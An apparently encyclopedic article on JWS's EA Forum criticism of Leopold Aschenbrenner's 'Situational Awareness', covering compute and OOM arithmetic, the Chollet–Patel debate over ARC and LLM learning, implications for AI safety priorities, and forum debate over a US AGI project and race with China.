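# JWS's criticism of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" on the EA Forum

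## What Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024, and where JWS stood

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence. He argued that it was plausible that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across cognitive work, would arrive by 2027, and that the United States government would end up leading the effort to build it, in a race with China. JWS is the pseudonym of a writer on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. JWS had worked professionally on AI and machine learning. They did not believe that scaling up existing systems would lead to AGI, and they thought Aschenbrenner's worldview needed much harder questioning than it was getting. They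 responded to it in several separate texts.

JWS appears not to have written a post about the essay itself. Their relevant writings are a comment of 5 June 2024 on *JWS's Quick takes*, the page where they put short remarks, a long post of 16 June, and replies to readers under that post. The post, *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, is about an interview between the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher François Chollet, and mentions Aschenbrenner only in an aside. Another user, Deogin, wrote a long critique of the essay on the Forum, *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), which mainly targets the essay's national-security framing.

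Aschenbrenner started at Columbia University at fifteen, graduated as valedictorian at nineteen and later joined OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024. He says, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* (The New Atlantis), that he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. He then founded an investment fund for AGI and launched it alongside the 165-page essay, which *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) dates to 4 June. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) notes his roots in the effective altruism movement.

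### Counting the OOMs

Nearly everything in the series depends on its first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, which is about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Aschenbrenner compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, with GPT-4, from 2023, after four years of scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power, more data and larger networks. He holds that models get predictably better with every tenfold increase in resources, so a forecaster can count the tenfold increases still to come and estimate how capable the models will be. He calls each tenfold increase an OOM, for order of magnitude. Tripling something is about half an OOM, and two OOMs are a factor of one hundred.

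He counts physical computing power first. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, he puts the training of GPT-2 at about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³, and GPT-4 at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. By these figures, GPT-4 took 2,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2 (his text says 3,000 to 10,000, an immaterial difference). Over the previous 15 years, training compute for the leading systems had grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year, close to five times the pace of Moore's law, mainly because companies spent vastly more money. He thinks another 2 OOMs are very likely by the end of 2027, on a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He considers a third plausible if someone spends $100 billion or more.

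The second quantity is algorithmic efficiency, or how much less computing power a better method needs to reach the same performance. In image recognition, where researchers published openly and the data are good, efficiency rose by about 0.5 OOMs a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, though Aschenbrenner concedes that the error bars there are wider, partly because the leading labs had stopped publishing. He also cites prices as evidence, since GPT-4 cost about as much to use at launch as GPT-3 had, despite being far more capable. He expects algorithmic efficiency to add 1 to 3 OOMs by the end of 2027, with 2 as his best guess. He multiplies physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", the quantity he projects.

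Aschenbrenner acknowledges the most obvious obstacle, a shortage of new training data. Leading models already train on much of the useful internet, and research he cites finds almost no further gain from repeating the same text after about sixteen passes. He writes that progress would plateau without something new, but thinks the labs will probably find ways for models to learn more from less data, for instance by practising on problems and learning from their failures. He cites the precedent of AlphaGo, the Go program that learned from human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Because Go has a clear winner, AlphaGo's success is weaker evidence about open-ended work, and Aschenbrenner himself allows "a very real chance" that progress stalls for lack of data.

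### Unhobbling and the schoolchild

The third ingredient, "unhobbling", is hard to quantify. It is Aschenbrenner's word for changes that release abilities a trained model already has. For example, an LLM will usually fail a hard mathematics problem if it must answer immediately, but it does much better if it can work step by step. Human feedback, tools, longer inputs and software that breaks a task into stages also count as unhobbling. On a set of tasks for AI agents from METR, an organisation that evaluates models, GPT-4 scored 5% as a raw model, 20% in its release version, and nearly 40% with better training and tooling around the same base model.

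Aschenbrenner thought the biggest gain still to come was from test-time compute, the computing power a model spends while answering. He estimated that GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of reasoning coherently, equivalent to a person thinking for a few minutes. Millions of tokens would be more like several months of work. In a 2021 experiment with the board game Hex, Jones had found that about 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of extra test-time compute could replace 1 OOM of training compute. If something similar held for language, 4 OOMs more test-time compute would be worth about 3 OOMs more training compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, since Hex is a small closed world. In the essay, this gain is what turns a chatbot into what he calls a drop-in remote worker, an agent that joins a company and works on its own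 for weeks to finish a project.

Aschenbrenner connects OOMs of computing to levels of ability by comparing the models with a growing child. GPT-2 was roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, so AI was developing about three times as fast as a child. Another jump of the same size would bring it to the level of PhDs and leading experts. He calls the analogy "highly imperfect", but without it he couldn't draw conclusions about jobs from the OOMs.

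He supports it by pointing to how quickly models' benchmark scores rose. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best models scored about 5% when it came out in 2021. Machine learning researchers in a survey expected little progress. Within about a year the best score was 50%, and by the time of the essay it was over 90%. This is good evidence that people who predicted scaling would not raise exam scores were repeatedly wrong. JWS's later objections start with the separate question of whether exam scores measure how close models are to doing a researcher's job.

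He concludes from these pieces that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". His working test for AGI is whether a model can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Elsewhere in the chapter he is firmer ("We are on course for AGI by 2027"), but near the end he acknowledges large error bars and lists ways the forecast could fail.

### Working the sum

OOMs are logarithms, so the two yearly rates add. Physical compute and algorithms each contribute 0.5 OOMs a year, which makes 1 OOM a year, or 4 OOMs (a factor of 10,000) over the four years to the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner gives a range of 3 to 6 OOMs for the period, with a best guess of about 5, a factor of 100,000. The second, third and fourth rows of the table show the total when either rate, or both, is halved.

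| Assumption | Compute, OOMs a year | Algorithms, OOMs a year | Total by end of 2027 | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates as stated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 OOMs | 10,000 times |
| Compute growth halved | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3 OOMs | 1,000 times |
| Algorithmic gains halved | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 OOMs | 1,000 times |
| Both halved | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 OOMs | 100 times |
| Aschenbrenner's best guess | – | – | about 5 OOMs | 100,000 times |

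Aschenbrenner's best guess is 5 OOMs, ten times more than the 4 OOMs implied by the trend lines alone. One way to reach 5 is to add his central figure for algorithms, 2 OOMs, to the 3 OOMs of compute that he calls plausible, which assumes the $100 billion cluster. The extra OOM matters because he puts the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 4.5 to 6 OOMs, so 5 more would be enough to repeat it but 4 would fall a little short.

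Halving both rates leaves a hundredfold increase, below the bottom of his range. It also delays a 5-OOM increase, counted from the end of 2023, from the end of 2028 to the end of 2033. Aschenbrenner doesn't think the growth can go on that long. In an addendum, he describes the 2020s as a decade of one-time gains, because spending on a single cluster can't rise much past a trillion dollars and chips can only be specialised for AI once. If the scale-up doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, he writes, AGI might be a long way out. Slower growth would therefore weaken his case as well as delay the date.

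This arithmetic excludes unhobbling, which he thinks has mattered about as much as either of the other two. Someone who accepts his guess about test-time compute could subtract 2 OOMs from the table and still expect a very large jump.

### Superintelligence and the national project

Aschenbrenner uses AI research as his test because he thinks automating it would be enough to set off the rest of the progress he predicts. The next chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, argues that this job can be automated without robots or laboratories, since it happens entirely on computers. He estimates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading lab when he wrote. He supposes that this million-fold increase in effort speeds up algorithmic progress only tenfold, from 0.5 OOMs a year to 5. That would be another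 jump the size of GPT-2 to GPT-4 in a single year, starting from systems that already match expert researchers. The result would be superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than any human, by the end of the decade.

Aschenbrenner devotes much of the chapter to what might slow this down. He thinks the most serious bottleneck is that automated researchers would have no more computing power for experiments than human researchers do. He expects them to waste less of it, because they would write fewer bugs and have better intuitions about which experiments are worth running. He also passes on a counterargument from a friend, James Bradbury, who asks why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to what the leading labs achieve if more research effort speeds up progress so much. The tenfold figure is a judgement about the net effect of these factors, and no experiment in the chapter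 measures it.

*The Free World Must Prevail* draws geopolitical conclusions from Aschenbrenner's predictions about superintelligence. It compares a lead of a year or two to the technological gap in the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground campaign and lost 292 people. He warns against underestimating China. It could already make chips at the same 7-nanometre scale as Nvidia's A100, a standard AI chip, and in a decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the whole United States has. It could steal the algorithms it lacked, because security at the American labs was so poor. He argues that a comfortable lead would also improve safety, since a country two years ahead could pause for six months without losing its lead, while a country two months ahead couldn't.

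In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be in charge of some form of AGI effort, which he calls "The Project". He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture in which the labs "voluntarily" merge, and doesn't think the government has to nationalise them. He expects it to come about much as the Manhattan Project did, or as the Covid response did in spring 2020, when the government ignored the virus for weeks and then spent trillions. He insists that he is mainly forecasting what governments do when a technology becomes this dangerous, but he also argues in favour of The Project, on the grounds that private companies can't keep the secrets safe and no chief executive should hold that much power. He calls it "the only sane one" of the available options.

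### JWS before the podcast post

JWS's doubts predated the essay. In a quick take of October 2023, they described the existential risk from AI (the danger that it ends humanity or ruins its future) as low in absolute terms but high enough to be concerned about. They were more bothered by the place the issue had taken in effective altruism. On 4 June 2024, the day Aschenbrenner published, they posted reflections on EA Global London, one of the movement's conferences. They wrote in a footnote that the case for "the overwhelming importance of AI" seemed under-argued and under-scrutinised. Answering a question later that day, they said that the movement's leaders and main funders had formed a consensus around AI safety and that many ordinary members had deferred to it, which JWS wanted to stop.

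Ben Millwood objected that a conference full of people interested in AI safety can't show that the world has stopped neglecting it. JWS accepted this and revised the complaint to say that AI safety was too large a part of EA. David Mathers put the chance of doom below 0.1% but warned fellow sceptics that even 1% is a lot, since with eight billion people it means 80 million expected deaths. JWS answered that arguments of this kind still needed far more scrutiny, given how much they had shaped the movement and its funding.

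JWS first mentioned the essay in that same reply, on 5 June. Another commenter, Phib, had said that insiders were growing more convinced about extreme outcomes from AI. JWS wrote that the Bay Area did seem convinced that AI was "the only game in town", put a question mark after it, and added in brackets that Aschenbrenner's "recent blog seems to validate this". The remark described what people around San Francisco believed and left open whether they were right. Phib thought they were, more or less, because AI had kept exceeding forecasts.

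The comment also contains what little JWS disclosed about their background. They worked on AI and machine learning in their day job, and added in a footnote that they had recently left it to try AI research. They promised a series of posts provisionally titled "Against the overwhelming importance of AI x-risk reduction". Eleven days later, JWS published the post on the Chollet interview. Near the top, they said that they were sceptical of much of the case for short AGI timelines and that they might very well be wrong.

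## JWS's objections to scaling and the 2027 date, and the replies

The post of 16 June 2024 is mostly a summary of Patel's interview with Chollet, who wrote a textbook on deep learning but thinks LLMs won't lead to AGI. JWS organized the summary by theme and put their own views in separate comments, so their claims are usually easy to tell from Chollet's. JWS sided with Chollet on most of the disputed points, and several of their objections concern specific steps of Aschenbrenner's argument.

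### The ARC puzzles

Much of the interview is about ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet introduced in a paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every square right. There is no partial credit. Here is an invented puzzle, smaller than the real ones, in which digits stand for colours and 0 for an empty square:

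```
            Input      Output

Example 1   3 0 0      0 0 0
            0 0 5      0 0 0
            0 0 0      3 0 5

Example 2   0 4 0      0 0 0
            0 0 0      0 0 0
            6 0 0      6 4 0

Test        0 0 7      ? ? ?
            2 0 0      ? ? ?
            0 0 0      ? ? ?
```

The coloured squares fall to the bottom of their columns, so the answer has 2 0 7 in the bottom row and nothing above it. Most people would see this within seconds. Memorising the answers to other puzzles doesn't help much, because the next one has a different rule.

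When JWS wrote, the best entry on the hidden test set, by Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, had scored 34%. Chollet keeps that set private so that the answers can't leak into training data. He put the average human score at 85%, but his test subjects came from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks, and Patel doubted that they were typical. JWS found a study in which children from about the age of six beat the average LLM on a simplified version, but noted that the children were visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam. The average human score was therefore uncertain, but the gap between people and LLMs was large. Patel said that his friends had thought it obvious that LLMs could solve the puzzles, but had then scored 25% on the public set with Claude 3 Opus, one of the leading models of the time.

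### Skill and intelligence

Chollet explains the low scores by distinguishing skill, which is being good at a particular task, from intelligence, which is the ability to master a new task quickly from very little data. He says that models can do well on most benchmarks by memorising, and he calls the leading models "interpolative databases" because they fill in the gaps between examples they have already seen. Enlarging the database improves exam results but not performance on unfamiliar tasks. His example was the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. He said that LLMs could only handle the versions that were common in their training data, which JWS doubted but then found to be true.

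JWS also made an argument from the philosophy of science. LLMs did well on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, but terribly on ARC. Patel expected LLMs to eventually do well on ARC, as they had on earlier benchmarks. JWS thought the contrast between the MMLU and ARC results refuted an assumption behind that expectation, "that current benchmarks are actually measuring progress towards AGI".

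Aschenbrenner needs that assumption to infer levels of ability from his count of OOMs. If a rising score on a mathematics benchmark mostly reflects wider coverage of familiar problems, then even a correct count gives him no grounds for predicting an AI that can do an expert researcher's work.

Patel countered that Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Chollet replied that a model which could generalise like that would also do well on ARC, and JWS wasn't sure who had the better argument. Patel also cited Scale AI's test of whether models had seen the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, during training. Many models had overfitted to the benchmark, but the leading ones showed little sign of it. Leaked answers therefore can't explain much of the leading models' success on that test. They could still have memorised types of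 problem, which is closer to what Chollet meant.

One commenter thought it odd to put so much weight on a single benchmark, ARC. The next generation of models had usually passed tests that people had called fundamentally difficult for LLMs, as "Situational Awareness" also points out, so picking ARC because models had not yet beaten it looked like survivorship bias. The commenter added that people who believed in scaling had predicted the performance of large models much better than mainstream academics had. This is a good reason to expect ARC scores to rise, but weaker evidence about AGI, because the two sides disagree about what the benchmarks measure.

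A sceptic who dismisses each benchmark as soon as models beat it can never be proved wrong. JWS partly avoided this by saying in the comments that they would "definitely" change their opinions if a system beat ARC within the limits of Chollet's prize competition. Their new opinions would depend on how the system had done it, so they were still largely free to decide what a success would show.

### Whether a model with fixed weights can learn

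An LLM's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When someone sends it a prompt, the software uses the weights to compute an output but doesn't change them. JWS concluded that "in some fundamental sense" LLMs never learn anything after training.

Cole's 34% is consistent with this objection because his model's weights changed during the test. His team had first trained the model on millions of artificial ARC puzzles, then trained it a little more on the examples in each new puzzle during the test. Chollet distinguished this from ordinary prompting, and JWS agreed that it belonged to a different paradigm from making LLMs larger. If they are right, the objection weakens Aschenbrenner's unhobbling forecast. His drop-in remote worker would have to get to know a company and its projects over weeks, and a system that learns nothing after training would struggle to do that.

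Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, soon posed a harder challenge to JWS's argument. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write many candidate programs for each ARC puzzle, then searched them for one that worked. This system got 50% on the public evaluation set. JWS praised the work but objected to comparing the figure with Cole's 34%, because the public puzzles were easier than the hidden ones and their answers were online. Greenblatt had also used about 1,000 times as much computing power per puzzle as Cole's team.

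JWS also gave most of the credit for the score to Greenblatt rather than GPT-4o, since Greenblatt had written long prompts with step-by-step reasoning and converted the grids to text because the model's vision was unreliable. Greenblatt answered that this was little work compared with the hundreds or thousands of researcher-years behind GPT-4o. He thought GPT-2 or GPT-3 would score almost nothing in the same setup because they could hardly write code. This is a strong reply because, if he was right about the older models, the score rises with the kind of improvement Aschenbrenner counts even when the prompts and software stay the same.

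JWS fell back on a distinction between an LLM and a system that contains one. Greenblatt compared this to denying that humans went to the moon because it was humans plus culture plus organisations that did. The label hardly matters to Aschenbrenner's argument, since he counts added software as unhobbling. JWS's better point was that such systems are harder to scale than an LLM alone, and that tooling built for ARC would probably make a system less useful for other tasks. If a skilled person has to build the tooling for every new kind of job, adding compute won't be enough to increase ability.

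Greenblatt pointed out that a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, do change and can hold what it has picked up. Someone who won't call this learning should also say that a person learns nothing in the first minute, because only the brain's transient activity has changed by then. Another commenter compared the model to a person who remembers a six-digit confirmation code just long enough to type it in. JWS kept their view for the time being, but said they were open to changing it and would read more about the subject. They were right to hesitate, because a model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one session to the next but might still work out a new rule within a session. The low ARC scores suggested that models were bad at this, but that evidence didn't depend on whether the weights were fixed.

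### Reasoning and the automated researcher

Even Patel's most enthusiastic friends didn't think scale alone would be enough for AGI, but they thought it was the main thing and that the remaining pieces would be easy to add. Chollet thought the remaining piece, slow and deliberate reasoning, was the hard part, and JWS agreed. JWS cited the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who considers the ability to discover new kinds of action the most important step towards human-level AI. Russell also says a breakthrough could come at any time, but JWS expected achieving one to be much harder than building larger models.

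JWS made their most specific objection to "Situational Awareness" in a comment written before the post. Aschenbrenner says that automating AI research "is all it takes" to set off much faster progress. JWS disagreed, and said that doing so would be "really, really hard" anyway. They wrote that it might be all it takes "because that problem is already AGI complete", meaning that nobody could solve it without already having AGI.

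Aschenbrenner could accept the last part, since he uses the job of an AI researcher as his test for AGI. The remaining dispute is whether larger LLMs with better tools could do that job by 2027. JWS doubted it because science is creative and open-ended, and sometimes requires a radical change of belief. JWS also cited the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, who argue that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, and inferred from this that science can't, in some sense, be automated. The inference is weak, because human physicists make discoveries even though nobody can predict what they will discover.

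Another user asked JWS whether they meant LLMs or any possible AI. JWS conceded that a digital emulation of a human scientist could do science, but wouldn't call that automation. So JWS had no objection in principle to a machine that does research, and their case against 2027 depends on how hard such a machine would be to build.

Greenblatt asked what sceptics were confident that LLMs with fairly simple tooling would fail to do. JWS gave several predictions about systems based mainly on LLMs:

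- They were unlikely, in the near future, to consistently fool an interrogator who knew their weaknesses.
- They wouldn't develop aims of their own without human direction.
- They wouldn't become good at controlling robot bodies, especially in unfamiliar situations.
- They wouldn't exponentially increase the rate of scientific research or AI development. Scientists would use them as tools, and new problems would stay difficult.

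The last prediction contradicts Aschenbrenner's second chapter, where automated researchers speed up algorithmic progress tenfold. JWS added that a new breakthrough could prove these predictions wrong.

### From a trend line to a date

JWS's view of the 2027 date follows from these doubts. Before the post, they had written that claims of "AGI in 2/3 years" made little sense to them "unless you take an LLMs+scaling maximalist perspective". Aschenbrenner says his forecast only requires "believing in straight lines on a graph", but the lines he extends are for computing power and efficiency. Slower growth in those would delay his total, as the OOM arithmetic shows, whereas a missing idea might not arrive however large the total grows. JWS thought that if AGI needs breakthroughs, which nobody can predict, drawing straight lines is a poor way to forecast it.

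Patel's own view was more conditional than Aschenbrenner's. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), Patel wrote that if scaling kept working, there was reason to expect AI that could automate most cognitive labour by 2040, or much sooner. If it didn't, the path to AGI looked much longer. Kannegieter likewise thought the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's date needed more scrutiny.

JWS made the same complaint about a well-known model of AI progress by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in effective altruism. JWS said the model relied entirely on the assumption that scaling current methods would lead to AGI, and that "that assumption is everything". A commenter thought this overstated, because the model allowed for much more than larger LLMs, including new kinds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). JWS pointed to Davidson's own summary, in which AGI comes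 from improving current approaches, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms". The argument depends on how much change still counts as the current paradigm. The same question applies to Aschenbrenner, who expects the labs to invent new training methods when they run short of data.

JWS wrote little else about Aschenbrenner by name. In the post, they complained that Patel had grilled Chollet for an hour after spending four hours "mostly soft-balling Aschenbrenner and laughing about buying galaxies". They thought Aschenbrenner's perspective needed a grilling "OOMs more". In the comments, they named him first ("Aschenbrenner for sure") among people in the Bay Area who expected AGI in under five years, but admitted that their impression of the area came from Twitter. These complaints are about how people were discussing AI and aren't evidence against the forecast.

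Later that year, JWS (2024) questioned whether the essay represented effective altruism, because many effective altruists had disagreed with it. JWS suspected the essay had gone viral partly because what many people see in powerful AI "is power itself". They called their view "somewhat AGI-sceptical" and said they could easily imagine being persuaded out of it.

### What follows for AI safety

JWS also concluded that if Chollet was right, this was "strong evidence that work on AI Safety is not overwhelmingly valuable", and this claim met the most resistance. Effective altruists compare causes by their importance, tractability (how much difference extra work would make) and neglectedness. JWS argued that without the belief in scaling, nobody would know much about what AGI would look like, so safety work would be less tractable and there would be no clear way to make this comparison.

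Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, agreed that LLMs would probably plateau but rejected JWS's conclusion. He compared AGI to extremely capable aliens who are almost certain to reach Earth at some unknown date, and LLMs to dots in the sky that a scientist mistakes for them. The scientist announces that the aliens will arrive in five to ten years, and the public finally takes an interest, but the dots turn out to be meteors. Discovering the mistake only puts everyone back where they were before the announcement, so it is no reason to stop preparing for the aliens.

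Byrnes also answered the point about tractability. He was studying how to make AGI safe if it works like the human brain, and he thought some of the projects on his list would be useful for any kind of AGI. Better institutions for cooperation between companies and governments would be too. But JWS's argument holds for safety work that depends on how today's LLMs operate, which might not carry over to other kinds of AGI. Byrnes himself complained that many people in the field confidently assumed the first AGIs would resemble LLMs.

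JWS replied that they didn't think anyone knew the aliens in the allegory were coming, and that there were proven ways to do good in the meantime, such as buying bednets against malaria. This is a different argument, and Chollet doesn't support it. As Byrnes pointed out, Chollet expected AGI between 2038 and 2048, only 14 to 24 years after the interview. That was slightly earlier than the 2050 median that Byrnes gave for Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher whose shortened timelines JWS had criticised in the post.

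Suppose that accepting Chollet's view cuts someone's probability of AGI by 2027 from 50% to 1%, but leaves their probability of AGI by 2050 at 50%. Plans that are useful only if AGI arrives by 2027 lose nearly all their value, while research that takes fifteen years loses very little. Chollet's view also might not rule out an early date. The user who shared the interview on the Forum pointed out that if only one idea is missing, someone could have it tomorrow, and existing hardware might already be powerful enough to use it.

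Chollet's argument supported JWS's conclusion only if AGI was unlikely for a long time. Another commenter asked whether JWS put the chance of AGI within 50 years below 10%. JWS wouldn't give a number and described themselves as "deeply uncertain" in the Knightian sense, meaning that the uncertainty can't usefully be expressed as a probability. Many of the arguments they had seen relied on either deference to other people's subjective probabilities or extending straight lines on graphs, and JWS found neither convincing.

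JWS explained this position more fully a few months later. Sceptics often compare the case for AI risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists is enough reason to believe. Defenders reply that the probabilities of AI catastrophe aren't small. According to JWS, this reply misses the complaint, which is about acting on subjective beliefs with no clear connection to an empirical track record, especially where politics and power are involved. But people often act without such a track record. Greenblatt noted in another discussion that nobody calls it Pascalian to campaign for a policy that might reduce the chance of nuclear war, and there is no series of past nuclear wars to test such a policy against.

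Refusing to use probabilities also undercuts JWS's own inference. If no probability applies to AGI, it is hard to see how Chollet's being right could be "strong evidence" about the value of preparing for it. In the reply to Byrnes, JWS made the more modest claim that, without the urgency and the certainty, AI shouldn't count as the world's "most pressing problem" unless one makes further controversial philosophical assumptions. Someone could accept that and still think, as Byrnes did, that the work was worth doing.

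## The national project and the race with China, 2024 to 2026

JWS disputed Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI, but they seem never to have objected in writing to the conclusions he drew from it about China and a government-led project. JWS's quick takes don't discuss the race, and JWS didn't comment when the Forum debated a proposal for an American AGI programme in November 2024. They did make two general arguments about AI and political power that year, but neither was about the essay. The consequences for The Project set out below are therefore inferences, and JWS may not have accepted them.

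### Power and legitimacy

On 20 July 2024, a week after a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump, JWS wrote that many people in Silicon Valley were now openly supporting Trump, and that many were sympathetic to "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), whose followers want AI to advance as fast as possible. JWS thought the AI safety movement was partly to blame, for instance because it had pushed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that had provoked a backlash. JWS also expected Trump to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI if he won, which Trump did on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

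JWS's general point was that "one cannot expect to wield power successfully without also having legitimacy". In a footnote, they added that even overwhelming force depends on legitimacy, giving the example of Alexander the Great, who couldn't get his army to cross the river Hyphasis. Another user, Iyngkarran Kumar, thought the movement was losing because careful analysis does badly on Twitter, and wanted blunter articles. JWS, by contrast, thought the movement's standards of argument were too low for the power it was seeking, and that people who might end up criminalising existing open-source models needed a much more persuasive case.

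Greenblatt replied that JWS was "reading into twitter way too much". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disagreed and called Twitter a leading indicator of a change that could reshape American politics. JWS conceded that Twitter was a noisy signal, but said that people outside the Bay Area had few other ways to follow opinion there. David Mathers mentioned a New York Times article which claimed that Silicon Valley was still liberal overall. They were debating whether the mood had really changed, and nobody disputed the principle about legitimacy.

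If JWS's principle is right, it applies to The Project. A government that took charge of AGI would need years of funding from Congress, cooperation from competing companies, and at least some tolerance from the public. A secret programme based on forecasts that most voters have never heard of might lose all three after one failure or one election. Aschenbrenner reasonably answers that an elected government has a better claim to control superintelligence than a chief executive does. The original Manhattan Project also counts against JWS's principle, because it produced a bomb even though hardly anyone knew it existed and the public couldn't consent to it. Perhaps a wartime government had enough legitimacy to act without that consent. If so, it is unclear whether an American government would have as much in peacetime.

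### Acting on subjective probabilities

JWS's other argument, made in October 2024 about Pascal's wager, objects to political action that rests on subjective beliefs without an empirical track record. This argument seems to count more heavily against The Project. The case for The Project requires that AGI arrives soon, that it gives whoever has it a decisive military advantage, and that China will race for it. Aschenbrenner supports these claims with trend lines and historical analogies, which by JWS's standard are probably too little to justify a programme of this size.

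The Manhattan Project had more evidence behind it. Physicists had split uranium atoms in the laboratory before it began, and they could test whether a chain reaction would work. Aschenbrenner could say that the steady gains from scaling are similar evidence for AGI. JWS wouldn't have accepted this, because they doubted that the benchmarks measured progress towards AGI, so the disagreement about evidence depends on the disagreement about scaling. The same objection about evidence is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's opponents, because an international ban on AGI would need a great deal of political power too, and the case for one relies on estimates of danger that are just as subjective.

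The replies to JWS were about individuals, not governments. MichaelStJules estimated that one person working on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 50 in a million or less, and thought that devoting a career to such a small chance was Pascalian. Greenblatt replied to him that this is 1 in 20,000, and that people don't normally call it Pascalian to enter a lottery with those odds if the expected return is good. MichaelStJules said it depended on how much one had to give up, since voting takes an hour and a career takes decades. This exchange doesn't help much in assessing The Project, because the US government could have a large effect on how AGI turns out, if AGI is coming. JWS was asking where the probabilities come from, which these replies didn't address.

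### Direct objections to the race framing

Other Forum users did criticise this part of the essay directly. Deogin used securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience agrees. Measures that would normally be out of the question then become acceptable. The number of deaths can't be what makes something a security issue. If a country built a coal plant near its border and the pollution killed ten of its neighbour's citizens every year, nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant, but if the same country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option.

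Deogin relied on a 2023 thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied how the great powers had dealt with nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer and several other dangers. Sears found that they tended to fail when they treated a danger as a matter of national security, and did better when they treated it as a threat to all of humanity. Deogin counted 31 uses of "national security" in "Situational Awareness" and six of "humanity", and argued that an essay like this helps cause the race it predicts. The historical evidence is suggestive but doesn't settle whether the national security framing causes the failures. Governments may adopt that framing because cooperation already looks hopeless.

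Deogin also thought that Aschenbrenner had underestimated the risk of war. Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence could defeat even nuclear deterrents. A country that expected its rival to get such a weapon would have a reason to attack while it still could. The same fear might instead push both sides towards an agreement. Deogin thought this would be easier than it was in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, because nobody has superintelligence yet. In 1946 the Americans already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union wouldn't promise not to build one until they gave it up.

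Stephen Clare defended "Situational Awareness" in the comments. He thought Deogin had written as if governments were choosing between two stories, when the real issue was their incentives. Aschenbrenner does consider a treaty but calls it "fanciful". He argues that a government which understands AGI well enough to fear it will also realise that a lag of a few months could become permanent, so each side would be tempted to break the agreement and expect the other to do the same. Clare added that Aschenbrenner isn't a simple nationalist. Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants many different ones to flourish.

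Deogin admitted missing the passage on treaties, but answered that its conclusion depends on a particular theory of how states behave. If states want safety more than dominance, they might keep to an agreement. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was "far too dismissive of international cooperation". "Situational Awareness" gives the subject about 140 words in more than 160 pages, very little for a claim that rules out the main alternative to racing. The United States and the Soviet Union managed to limit anti-ballistic missiles during the Cold War. But Clare also said that critics had to show that the race was more dangerous on balance than trying to cooperate, because a failed attempt might spread the technology or entrench authoritarian governments. Deogin left most of that argument for later work.

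Aschenbrenner answers this kind of criticism in the essay itself, where he calls his position "AGI realism" and says that he is describing what governments will do, whether or not it is good. Several commenters found the description plausible. Seth Herd agreed with Deogin that Aschenbrenner hadn't shown a national race to be inevitable, but still thought Aschenbrenner was more likely than not to be right about the best course of action. Another user, jacobjacob, was already making plans based on something like Aschenbrenner's timeline and thought AGI might well become a national security matter, but felt that Aschenbrenner had written the essay to make its story come true, and suspected that its supporters had coordinated their praise on launch day. If jacobjacob is right, calling the essay realism isn't much of a defence, because a forecast that changes what governments do helps cause the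 result.

The case for an American lead also depends on how the government would use it. Another commenter, Phib, noted that Aschenbrenner thinks researchers could make superintelligence safe within months if the leading country had time to spare. Deogin doubted that a government would use its lead this way once it had convinced itself that it was in a race. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and in the late 1950s Americans worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that didn't exist. I think this is Deogin's best point, since the promise to slow down later is what makes the race sound compatible with safety.

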